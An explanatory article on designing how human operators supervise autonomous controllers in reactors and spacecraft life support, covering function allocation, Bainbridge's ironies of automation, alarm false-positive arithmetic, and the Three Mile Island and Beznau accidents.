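# Designing how operators work with autonomous controllers in power generation and life support

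## Autonomous controllers and the people who supervise them

An autonomous controller senses the state of a plant, decides what to do and does it, over a range of conditions, without a person approving each step. Engineers have built or proposed such controllers for nuclear reactors, power grids, spacecraft cabins and hospital ventilators. A human operator usually stays responsible for the result. The operator, who may work in a control room, in the cabin or at a bedside, sets goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Researchers call this supervisory control.

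Designers of such a system have to make a controller that runs the plant well and that the operator can understand, direct, stop and take over from. Meeting the operator's needs is largely the work of human factors engineering, which fits equipment and procedures to what people can notice, remember and do. How designers handle and test the interaction between operator and controller, and how much effort they spend on it compared with the control itself, are open questions in all of these industries.

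### The layers of control

One loop from a reactor and one from a spacecraft are enough to show how the layers fit together.

The reactor loop keeps the right amount of water in a steam generator, a tall vessel in which hot reactor coolant flows through U-shaped tubes and boils a separate body of water into steam for the turbine. Too little water leaves the reactor without a place to send its heat, while too much causes the steam to carry moisture that can damage the turbine blades. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training text, describes the loop in detail. Three detectors measure the water level over a 12-foot span in the upper part of the vessel. The controller's target level is 33% of that span at zero power, rises linearly to 44% at 20% power, and stays at 44% at higher power.

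A simple controller that opened the feedwater valve whenever the level dropped, and closed it whenever the level rose, would get this wrong. When the turbine draws more steam, the measured level goes *up* for a short time, although water is now leaving the vessel faster than it arrives. Engineers call this swell, and the opposite effect, when the turbine draws less, shrink. So the controller works from two errors at once, roughly as follows:

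D = (S − F) + K [ e + (1/T) ∫ e dt ]

Here S is the steam flowing out, F is the feedwater flowing in, e is the target level minus a deliberately delayed measurement of the actual level, K is a gain, and T is two minutes. A further controller turns D into a valve position. Just after a change, the flow term dominates and more water goes in, as it should. If the level is still off target minutes later, the integral has grown large enough to bring it back. This applies above 20% power; below that, the operator controls the level by hand with a smaller bypass valve.

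Crew members use up oxygen and breathe out carbon dioxide, faster when they exercise. The cabin loop keeps the air breathable by opening an oxygen supply valve and running fans and absorbent beds. According to *Space AI* (2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in space, humidity and ventilation must also be adjusted to crew activity, all within tight limits on power, mass and consumables.

The protection system works alongside the regulating loop and acts when regulation has failed. If two of the three level detectors in any steam generator read 11.5% or lower, the reactor shuts down and auxiliary feedwater pumps start. If two read above 69%, the turbine trips and the main feedwater supply closes. The same detectors serve both regulation and protection, so a selector circuit passes only the median reading to the controller. This prevents one faulty detector from driving the valve the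 wrong way while also weakening the protection against the resulting change in water level. A cabin is harder to protect this way because switching off the air supply would not make the crew safe. Protection there has to consist of alarms, backup supplies and shedding less important equipment.

The supervisory layer determines the setpoints that the regulating loops hold. For the steam generator, a fixed programme largely determines the setpoint, using turbine pressure as a proxy for power, and the operators choose the power. In the same plant, operators control the reactor coolant pressure setpoint more directly. They can place it anywhere from 1,700 to 2,500 pounds per square inch and normally leave it at 2,235. In a cabin, the crew or the ground team would set the carbon dioxide limit and decide when the absorbent beds run.

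The newest layer diagnoses faults and makes new plans. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes NASA's Vehicle System Manager, which combines planning, plan execution and fault management in software meant to run a space habitat while no crew is aboard. Its demonstration covered 13 real and simulated electrical loads, with detailed simulations of the power system and the air side of life support. The planner's constraints included never leaving a certain system off for more than 30 minutes. Such a constraint could prevent a power-saving plan from leaving a cabin without enough fresh air. The team later expanded the work to 24 loads and about 50 constraints.

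Recent designs put a language model or another learned system in this position and limit what it can do. *OperAItor* (2026) tests a language-model operator on a simulated chemical reactor and distillation column, with faults such as a failed pump or a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. The model may change permitted setpoints and start equipment, but it may not replace the regulating controllers or override the protective logic. *GURU* (2026) proposes a control system for a transportable microreactor in which a learned layer ranks possible actions. The system can veto any action, however highly it is ranked, and then runs about 100 variations of the chosen action through a physics model before sending any command to the machinery.

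### Automation and autonomy

The steam generator controller is automatic, but few engineers would call it autonomous, because it applies one fixed rule and has no alternative when that rule no longer fits. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) makes the same distinction. The regulating layer it describes needs no supervision inside its normal envelope, but outside that envelope a severe enough disturbance leads to a protective shutdown. The paper's reasoning model is meant to handle the conditions in between. An alarm or a periodic check triggers the model, which returns a diagnosis from a fixed vocabulary and one action from a bounded list. In this usage, autonomy means handling conditions for which nobody wrote the exact response in advance.

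The use of terms such as "autonomous" and "automatic" varies widely. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) puts an "autonomy loop" around a component as simple as a circuit breaker. It likens such low-level loops to reflexes and keeps the word "automatic" for the control loops inside them. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) starts its scale at automatic switching into a safe mode, and does not let the spacecraft carry out its own plans for handling faults without ground approval until Level 3. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a literature review by staff of the US nuclear regulator, reports that people in process control and aviation tend to write "adaptive automation" for systems that would otherwise count as agentic AI.

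Reactor specialists have also been working on the vocabulary. Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* considers a range from "highly automated" through "near autonomous" to "fully autonomous" operation. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) include a May report on the human factors of autonomous operation. Readers of reactor papers should probably check what an "autonomous" system may do without permission, since the word alone does not make that clear.

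### Core functions and interaction functions

An autonomous controller has four core functions: sensing, diagnosis, planning and actuation. For reactors, *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) divides the work into fault diagnosis, self-validation, forecasting and decision-making. In its assessment, a fully operational system was still far from its intended performance in September 2025. A controller also has interaction functions because a person works with it. The table lists the core and interaction functions side by side; its cabin entries are illustrative.

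| Function | Steam generator level | Cabin air |
|---|---|---|
| **Core:** sensing | Level, steam flow and feedwater flow | Oxygen and carbon dioxide pressure |
| Diagnosis | Telling swell from a real surplus of water | Telling a worn-out absorbent bed from a crew that is exercising |
| Planning | Choosing a rate of power change that keeps the level in range | Fitting bed operation around a power shortage |
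| Actuation | Moving the feedwater valve | Moving the oxygen valve, running fans |
| **Interaction:** informing | Showing actual and target level | Showing the carbon dioxide trend and forecast |
| Alerting | Alarm when steam flow and feedwater flow differ | Alarm when carbon dioxide climbs faster than activity explains |
| Accepting commands | Operator selects which flow sensor the controller uses | Crew asks for extra removal before exercise |
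| Handing over | Passing control to the operator as power falls below 20% | Returning a failed bed to the crew with a list of what the software tried |
| Yielding | Giving way when the operator switches to manual | Staying off after a crew member turns a fan off for repair |

During normal operation, the level stays at 44% whether or not the interaction functions work well. Testing normal operation will therefore reveal a bad valve controller long before it reveals a bad handover.

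### Dividing the work

Function allocation means deciding which functions go to people, which to machines and which to the physical properties of the plant. An older scale of automation, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, had ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that does everything and ignores the person. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing it. They described automation in more detail by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They proposed judging a design mainly by its effects on the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill.

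In carbon dioxide removal, for example, one design could automatically measure the gas and forecast its rise, recommend a second absorbent bed, and leave the crew to turn it on. Another could turn the bed on and report afterwards. The two designs might use identical sensors and forecasts but differ sharply in the later stages, and a single number for how automated each one is would not show where they differ. The degree of automation is the combined ranking, by stage and by level within each stage.

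The regulator's review adds physical processes to the list of candidates for performing a function. In its example, a tube ruptures in a steam generator. The reactor will probably shut down automatically, and the operator can shut it down if it does not. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator by closing valves and redirecting feedwater. Designers could automate some of those steps while the operator deals with harder decisions. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries heat away from the fuel without anyone controlling it. The review also warns that this passive cooling could fail, for example if a maintenance worker left a valve closed.

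### What the operator needs to know, and how it goes wrong

Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the state of the plant and its automation, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what will happen next. On the steam generator, an operator perceives that the level has risen to 50%, understands the rise as swell after a load increase, and foresees that it will fall back. An operator who only perceives the rise may cut the feedwater and send the level down towards the 11.5% trip. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), on measuring awareness in nuclear control rooms, lists late diagnosis, the wrong procedure and poor team coordination as the usual signs that awareness has declined.

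Someone is out of the loop when they have lost awareness or skill because a machine has been doing the work. Steam generator level control provides an early example. *Automatic steam generator control at low power*, a patent for automating the part that operators ran by hand, notes that many plants stay at steady high power, so operators seldom practise low-power level control. It also notes that many training simulators of the time reproduced the water's behaviour poorly. Shutdowns became rarer as operators gained experience. The inventors proposed more automation, which would remove the difficult task and most of the remaining practice.

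Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. A crew that stops comparing the cabin's carbon dioxide reading with a handheld meter because the two have always agreed may be complacent or sensible, depending on how often the fixed sensor drifts. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability in the current conditions. For example, an operator might rightly leave the level controller alone at steady power but watch it closely after a flow sensor has failed.

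Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. For example, an operator might wait for the feedwater valve to respond, unaware that a colleague has left it in manual. The obvious remedy is transparency, which means showing what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. A transparent level display might show that the controller is adding water despite a high reading, that it has classified the rise as swell, and the predicted time for the level to return to 44%. Work on AI in nuclear plants often discusses the "why" as explainability, as *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants* does.

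A handover is a transfer of control between operator and controller, in either direction. The level loop has one at 20% power, where the operator hands over to the controller as power rises and takes control back as power falls. An override is an operator action that stops, replaces or reverses what the machine is doing, such as a crew member closing an oxygen valve that the software has commanded open. The NRC manual uses the word more broadly. It lists four inputs that override the level controller: manual control by the operator and three automatic signals that shut off the main feedwater.

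### From running the plant to watching it

In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors psychologists at the US nuclear regulator, write that operators have for decades built their expertise by working analog controls, reading local indicators and noticing vibration or sound. In advanced reactors, they write, operators will supervise through digital displays and may do little by hand during routine operation. Operators will focus more on monitoring, diagnosis and handling exceptions, and their knowledge of the plant will depend on the displays.

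Some designs move the operator off site. HFES, the professional society for human factors specialists, describes the goal of running many reactors across a region from a single control centre. The microreactor in the GURU proposal would have to run itself for periods of time, while a distant supervisor, connected by a command link that may fail, keeps the authority to shut it down.

Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators to face long quiet periods followed by sudden demands, as they already do in existing plants. They worry that operators may have to re-engage in the middle of an abnormal event, that a person watching several units may act on the wrong one, and that manual skills may fade from lack of use. Operators may also trust the controller too much or too little, and those who trust it too little intervene needlessly. Beyond the control room, they note that a vendor may run the training,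 staffing may be lean, and a remote team with unclear authority may hesitate or take conflicting actions.

Their most useful distinction, I would argue on the evidence of the designs above, concerns what remains for the operator to do. 

Operators who may have to intervene in unforeseen conditions need to understand the automation and anticipate its limits, while those whose only control is a basic shutdown switch need far less understanding. Problems arise when designers staff a plant for the shutdown role but write emergency plans that rely on operators to intervene. Morrow and Hughes Green offer expert judgement about plants that mostly do not exist yet, so their account is more useful for identifying what to test than for estimating how large each problem will be.

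### Kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence is argument and calculation, including estimates of what automation costs and saves. Some comes from investigators who have reconstructed accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979. Experimenters use microworlds, which are simplified computer simulations of a plant, often with participants who are not professional operators. The NRC's test facility has a microworld called Rancor, which Idaho National Laboratory developed. Other experimenters put licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its control room closely enough for training. Engineers analyse designs on paper, committees write standards, hospitals and test habitats report on use in the field, and reviewers pool the research. Before a plant gets its licence, trained crews may run realistic scenarios on the finished design, a test called integrated system validation.

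These sources can disagree even when each study was done carefully. In a microworld, an experimenter can change one feature and repeat the trial many times, but the participants may have learned to run the plant only that morning. Licensed crews have years of training, procedures and teammates that can make up for a poor display, and they are expensive enough that studies tend to be small. Accident reports describe real plants and real consequences, but cover only events that went badly. A validation test can show that one design is acceptable, but not whether another would have been better.

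Situation awareness is also difficult to measure. Critics of the concept have pointed to circular reasoning, in which an investigator infers lost awareness from a bad response and then uses the lost awareness to explain that response. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the automation researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that models built on human information processing may fail to describe operators in complex systems, which would explain why the theory's predictions do not match observations from real work. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

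## Arguments and cost calculations about what to automate

Designers have to decide what a controller will do long before they have a plant to test it on, so they rely on arguments and cost calculations. Many of the arguments go back to Fitts's 1951 list of eleven comparisons between people and machines and Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The calculations mostly weigh missed faults against needless actions.

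### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its operators instead of removing them. Her argument has four premises: designers automate what they can, operators do the rest, skill and knowledge decay without use, and people are bad at watching for rare events. If all four hold, operators have to do the hardest work when conditions are worst and they have had the least practice.

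Bainbridge argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks nobody could think how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them. Bainbridge also thought designers' own errors could be a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that people who had collected figures on such errors were reluctant to publish them.

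Designers may decide what to automate on grounds other than technical difficulty, above all cost. Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology*, write that existing US nuclear plants must cut their operating and maintenance costs to stay viable, and they present automation as a way to do it. An owner with that aim will leave a task manual if automating it costs more than it saves. Operators are then left with the tasks that were too difficult or too expensive to automate, and no one has designed those tasks as a job for a person.

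A designer could also start by working out what people must do, and only then consider automating the rest. Kelly Dickerson of the US nuclear regulator shows a decision tree in the slides *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms of Autonomy* that follows this order where safety does not require complete automation. Where safety does require it but engineers cannot achieve it, the designer following the tree automates every function that they can, which is Bainbridge's first premise as a procedure. Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, recall that Robert Fuld had called formal allocation a frustrating way to design anything, and they were concerned that nobody had answered him.

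The second premise, that operators keep the rest, does not fully hold, because physical processes can do some of that work. In a large water-cooled reactor, the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor heats up, so operators don't have to stop a runaway reaction. Engineers can also add cooling that works by gravity or natural circulation, and make shutdown automatic. Bainbridge had already accepted much of this. She wrote that shutdown should be automatic where it is simple and cheap. In her view, failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

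The remaining processes have no safe "off" state, so someone has to stabilise them. Her example was an aircraft in flight, and a crewed cabin is another. The objection therefore weakens the premise considerably for some reactors but very little for life support. Even at those reactors, people do the maintenance and testing, and a mistake there can disable passive cooling long before anyone needs it.

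On the third premise, Bainbridge began with studies of operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators take few actions and bring the output smoothly to its target, while beginners make it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, particularly the sense of how hard to act and when. After years of monitoring, a good operator may perform like a beginner, waiting for the plant's response after each action and struggling to tell whether an odd response means a fault or a misjudged action. Operators tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter load than usual.

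Automation weakens operators' knowledge of the process, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time.

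Bainbridge recommended simulator training and a short period of hands-on control in every shift. She thought a primitive simulator was good enough for learning basic process behaviour, but not for practising fast reactions. The regulator's literature review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation*, by Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), gives two examples of training from other fields. US airport baggage screeners get training trials mixed in with their real work, and missile defence crews practise on a copy of a system that they may never operate for real.

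Simulator training helps, but it has limits. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training can teach only general strategies for such faults, and it can't tell an operator what the plant is doing now. Training also costs money, and Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in it. An owner who counts the wages saved by automation but leaves out the cost of simulator training therefore overestimates the savings.

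The fourth premise rests on laboratory studies of vigilance, from which Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because designers install it to decide faster and weigh more information than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

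Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that the falling detection rate in vigilance studies is better explained by forcing people to monitor than by a capacity running down. If he is right, the half-hour figure is not a constant of human nature, and it may not carry over from a laboratory display to a control room where people talk, move about and choose what to look at. But a quiet shift in front of an autonomous controller is enforced monitoring, or close to it. His account implies that the remedy is to redesign the job, since selecting more attentive people will not help much.

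Bainbridge explained how things could go wrong but did not estimate how quickly skills fade or how often takeovers fail. Her one anecdote about operators' attitudes even suggests that they were not passive watchers. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Still, people kept finding her argument useful. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three domains to look for ironies that had persisted.

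### The Fitts list and its critics

Research on function allocation began with a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It included this comparison, slightly shortened here.

| People surpassed machines at | Machines surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
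| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list means that designers should give each function to the person or the controller, whichever does it better. The controller would move the feedwater valve, and the person would work out why a reading looks strange.

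Most critics of Fitts's list have not disputed its individual entries. In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that once designers can describe a person's work in terms that apply equally to a machine, they no longer need the person. Fitts had seen the same paradox a year earlier, and by then he thought his list trivial and somewhat misleading. Sidney Dekker and David Woods later denied that people and computers have fixed strengths, since giving a task to a computer creates new human weaknesses. Bainbridge made the more practical objection that the list does not cover how people and machines work together, or how operators keep up their skill and motivation.

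*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends the list as a scientific theory. De Winter and Dodou argue that it is simple and describes fairly well which functions designers actually automate, namely the routine ones. They add that rival approaches, which emphasize teamwork and complementarity, seldom give an explicit answer on whether to automate a particular function. That criticism seems fair, but an accurate description of past choices is a weak guide to the next one, especially when the list of functions that people perform better than machines keeps shrinking. De Winter and Dodou already conceded in 2011 that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers and that machines beat people at some kinds of face recognition.

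Neither column of the list includes supervising a machine, although every transfer of work to a machine creates some supervision. This gap matters more as machines improve. The report containing the list did cover supervision, and it described several of Bainbridge's ironies three decades before she did. Fitts and his co-authors urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down, and they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill.

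### Moving tasks while the plant runs

The list and the early criticism of it were mostly based on the assumption that each function is permanently assigned to either a person or a machine. Dynamic allocation instead lets tasks move between the two during operation. Researchers usually call the automation *adaptive* if the system starts the change and *adaptable* if the operator does.

A system can shift tasks between person and machine according to the person's performance. Dickerson and colleagues describe one such method for a person and a robot assembling a device together. An algorithm first divides the tasks by how demanding they are. It then tracks the person's speed and errors, passes more tasks to the robot when the person falls behind, and returns them when the person recovers. The shift can also depend on workload. Bainbridge describes a 1979 study in which the computer took over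 decisions once the operator had one other task waiting, or three if an autopilot was already flying. Designers can move a whole task, split it so that the machine finds the problem and the person decides, or change the nature of the task.

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* applies the idea to its example of a ruptured steam generator tube, in which automation could take over isolating the damaged generator. A written procedure specifies the steps, which come in quick succession: cutting main feedwater to that generator, closing its main steam isolation valve, closing the steam line drains and blowdown valves, and sending auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Meanwhile, either the operator or the software could watch the displays that track natural circulation.

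The example leaves out much of the dynamic part, including what triggers the transfer and who confirms that the software has isolated the right generator. It also treats natural circulation as an inherent property of the plant, but the paper elsewhere lists it as an engineered passive feature, which people can disable by mistake.

Some older findings give designers reason to be careful with adaptive systems that offer help when workload is high. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. She also quotes an observation that people let the computer do most of the work when things were quiet and overrode it much more often when they were busy. An adaptive system may therefore offer help just when operators are least inclined to accept it.

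### What the regulator's review found

US nuclear guidance on function allocation, which licence applicants must address, rests largely on research from before 1983. Dickerson and colleagues searched three databases with 64 keywords to see whether anything better had appeared since, and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to 2,088 by title, 638 by abstract and 164 by a quick reading of the full text, and kept 123 in the final set.

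Over 39% of the 123 papers reviewed were qualitative: they described possible divisions of work but offered no measurements for choosing between them. Nearly 25% were quantitative, often using a model or simulation, and about 27% combined the two approaches. The reviewers found no meaningful trend towards quantitative work over time, which is a little surprising given that computing became cheaper over those four decades. A designer looking for a tested formula will therefore find less than the size of the literature suggests.

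Dickerson and colleagues report that the 111 reviewed papers that discussed keeping people in the loop favoured dynamic over fixed allocation for maintaining awareness, managing workload, preserving skills and smoothing transfers of control. Most recommended that the operator control the switching, partly to avoid surprises. They also strongly favoured moderate automation, in which the machine either waits for approval or acts and leaves the operator a limited time to intervene.

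This agreement is limited evidence because it is a count of positions, with no pooled estimate of how large the benefits were or in which kinds of plant they appeared. People who publish on dynamic allocation also presumably tend to think it promising. The recommendation may be hard to follow in practice, since operators have the most to gain from shedding tasks when they are overloaded and have the least attention to spare for arranging it.

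The search also had limits. The reviewers left out driving research because they judged its tasks too different from process control, although Dickerson's slides list driving among the fields to include. They excluded the medical human factors literature, so the findings do not draw on the research closest to ventilators. They found few technical reports, which are often hard to obtain from companies and agencies but may hold much of the practical experience. They also dropped any keyword that returned more than 1,000 results, and gave function allocation itself as an example of a topic that broad. To compensate, they sensibly searched the reference lists of the papers they had, and found 44 more sources that met their criteria. That is a lot next to a final set of 123, which suggests that the keyword search missed a good deal.

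### Comparing expected costs

A more direct approach is to put numbers on a single decision. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* surveys frameworks for whole systems, whereas Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion for one narrow job: should a person or a machine detect a failure? Their method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for each candidate, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure in the first place. A simplified version in the same spirit leaves out the benefits and treats each detection as leading straight to an action:

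cost = p × P(miss) × C(miss) + (1 − p) × P(false action) × C(false)

p is the probability that a fault is present on a given occasion. P(miss) is the chance of failing to act when there is a fault, and P(false action) is the chance of acting when there is none. The two C terms are the costs of those mistakes. The designer calculates the total for the person and for the machine and picks whichever has the lower total.

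In a hypothetical case, a fault is present on 1 occasion in 100, and missing it costs 100 units. The human misses 10% of faults and acts falsely 0.1% of the time, while the machine misses 1% and acts falsely 1% of the time. The machine misses a tenth as many faults but acts falsely ten times as often, so which of them has the lower expected cost depends on the cost of a false action.

| Cost of a false action | Expected cost, human | Expected cost, machine |
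|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 20 | 0.120 | 0.208 |

The machine saves 0.09 units per occasion by missing fewer faults, but it loses 0.00891 times the loss from a false action. These amounts are equal when a false action loses about 10.1 units (0.09 ÷ 0.00891). If it loses more than that, the human is the better choice.

The break-even calculation shows why the same detector might be given different authority in different places. Starting a spare pump needlessly does little harm, so the machine should start it automatically. But closing a cabin's oxygen valve when there is no leak could do nearly as much harm as missing one, so the machine should perhaps only warn the crew. The rarity of the fault also matters. If it is present on 1 occasion in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the break-even point falls to about 1, because the machine has far fewer real faults to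 catch and just as many chances to act needlessly.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. These criteria could matter in life support, where a designer may refuse to accept even a small chance of killing the crew, no matter how many nuisances that would avoid.

### Why most alarms can be false

Rare faults also cause trouble when the machine warns instead of acting, because most warnings can be false even if the alarm is accurate. Suppose a fault is present in 1 check out of 1,000, and an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off falsely in 1% of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, it will detect 99 of the 100 faults and give 999 false alarms in the 99,900 healthy checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, will be real.

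Detecting more faults would hardly make the alarm more trustworthy, since an alarm that caught every fault would still be right only about 9% of the time. Cutting false alarms tenfold would make about half the alarms real. Requiring two out of three detectors to agree, as the steam generator protection system does, would raise the share of real alarms to about 77% and miss fewer faults than a single detector. That holds only if the detectors err independently, which they will not if, for example, the same technician has miscalibrated all three.

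Dickerson notes that older control rooms have up to 2,500 alarms. If each behaved like the alarm above, a single round of checks would produce about 25 false alarms and two or three real ones. Bainbridge thought operators of large plants could not find the right place quickly without alarms, and might need "alarms on alarms", but she warned that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them.

False alarms easily lead operators to distrust a system. If only 9% of alarms are real, there is a nearly 40% chance that an operator's first ten will all be false. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness in human-agent teamwork* summarises research in which a single error by automation markedly lowered people's trust in it. When people had expected a great deal of the machine, their trust fell more steeply than it would have after a human mistake. In *Humans and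 Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse, or relying on automation too much, from disuse, or relying on it too little, as when an operator starts silencing alarms without looking.

It is hard to call the operator's *belief* irrational, though, because someone who assumes that each of these alarms is false will be right ten times out of eleven. Telling operators to trust the alarm more would make their judgement less accurate, so the solution has to be a better alarm or a quick way to check it.

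### Where the probabilities come from

All of these calculations assume known error rates, which are difficult to measure for rare faults. To be 95% confident that a machine misses fewer than 1% of faults, a tester would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If a fault turns up once in 1,000 checks, that means roughly 300,000 checks of a real plant. Testers normally inject simulated faults instead, so the rate they measure applies only to the kinds of faults they thought of.

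The rates also change once people rely on the machine. Suppose the person in the invented case stays on as a backup. If that person still caught 90% of faults, whether or not the machine caught them, the two together would miss only 0.1%. But a person who has learned that the machine is nearly always right may check less, and the faults the machine misses may be the difficult ones. If the person catches only 40% of those faults, the pair will miss 0.6%, which is fewer than the machine would miss alone but six times as many as the designer calculated.

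Skill loss can also distort the original comparison. If, after some years of automation, the human would miss 30% of faults instead of 10%, the break-even cost of a false action rises from about 10 to about 32. The case for the machine then looks much stronger than when the designer first made it, although the machine has not improved. Someone who repeats the calculation will conclude that the decision to automate was right, and may automate more. To notice the skill loss, they would need a record of how well people did the job before automation, and measurements of how people and machines perform together at different degrees of automation.

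## What accident investigations show

Investigators reconstruct a single event that went badly, sometimes second by second, to determine what the machine did and how the operators interpreted it. Their findings can explain why a trained crew did the wrong thing, but they do not provide the error rates that a cost calculation needs. The seven main events here took place at four nuclear plants, on two power grids, and in an airliner, whose cabin, like a spacecraft's, needs a controlled air supply.

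### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The automation worked well for the first few seconds. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the turbine shut down within two seconds. The reactor coolant heated up and expanded, which opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the coolant at a high enough pressure to prevent boiling. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down.

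The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it. At about two minutes, low pressure automatically started two large pumps that injected roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute, which was the right response to a leak.

A light on the control panel showed that the power that opened the valve was off, but not whether the valve had moved. The Commission noted that the plant had added this light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, so a fix for one incident helped to cause the next. The operators could also see the water level in the pressurizer rising. That would normally mean there was plenty of coolant, but steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer. The panel displayed temperature and pressure but did not indicate that the two together meant boiling. More than 100 alarms went off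 early in the accident, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

The crew believed that the valve was shut and that the system was too full. Their training had warned them against "going solid", or letting the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285°F, above the 200°F that one emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve. But the crew knew that a small leak often kept the pipe near 200°F, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, thought the extra heat came from the valve having opened briefly.

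So Edward Frederick, one of the operators, switched off one injection pump and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew then drained more water out. Shortly after 5 a.m., the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators switched off all four to protect them. A backup valve was finally closed at 6:22 a.m., but the crew did not restore a sustained high flow of injection until 8:26. By then the core was severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped this damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the crew had not cut back the injection.

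A better interface would have had to show the valve's true position and how close the coolant was to boiling. Most of the necessary measurements already existed. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, argued in a separate statement that the instruments covered a wide enough range for diagnosis but that the control room displayed only part of it. The other commissioners agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements would have helped the operators significantly.

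The Commission also examined why nobody had made those improvements. Safety analysts had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, which develop so fast that equipment has to respond without operators. Smaller leaks are more likely and develop more slowly, and the response to them may depend on people, but analysts had studied them much less. The firm that designed the plant had never systematically checked how well the control room would work in a serious accident. Roger Mattson, a safety director at the NRC, told the Commission that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving operators out of an analysis seemed cautious.

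### The same fault at Beznau

Five years earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at the Beznau plant in Switzerland. NRC's *Transmittal of Reports Regarding Foreign Reactor Operating Experiences* (1979) includes the manufacturer's report on the incident and a later staff memo. At Beznau, too, the pressure fell, steam formed in the coolant, and the pressurizer level reading went off the top of its scale. But the operator closed the backup valve two or three minutes after the reactor shut down. The core stayed covered, and the fuel was undamaged.

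In the Beznau control room, an indicator connected to a switch on the valve's stem showed the valve's actual position. The operator also saw pressure and temperature rising in the tank that catches the discharge. NRC staff thought this had probably given the operator enough information to diagnose the problem quickly.

Beznau and Three Mile Island are about as close to a controlled comparison as accidents offer, but they still differed in important ways. Beznau's main feedwater kept running throughout, so the crew could still remove heat and had one fewer problem to think about. The Beznau incident also began at 11:20 in the morning, whereas the Three Mile Island crew were on the night shift.

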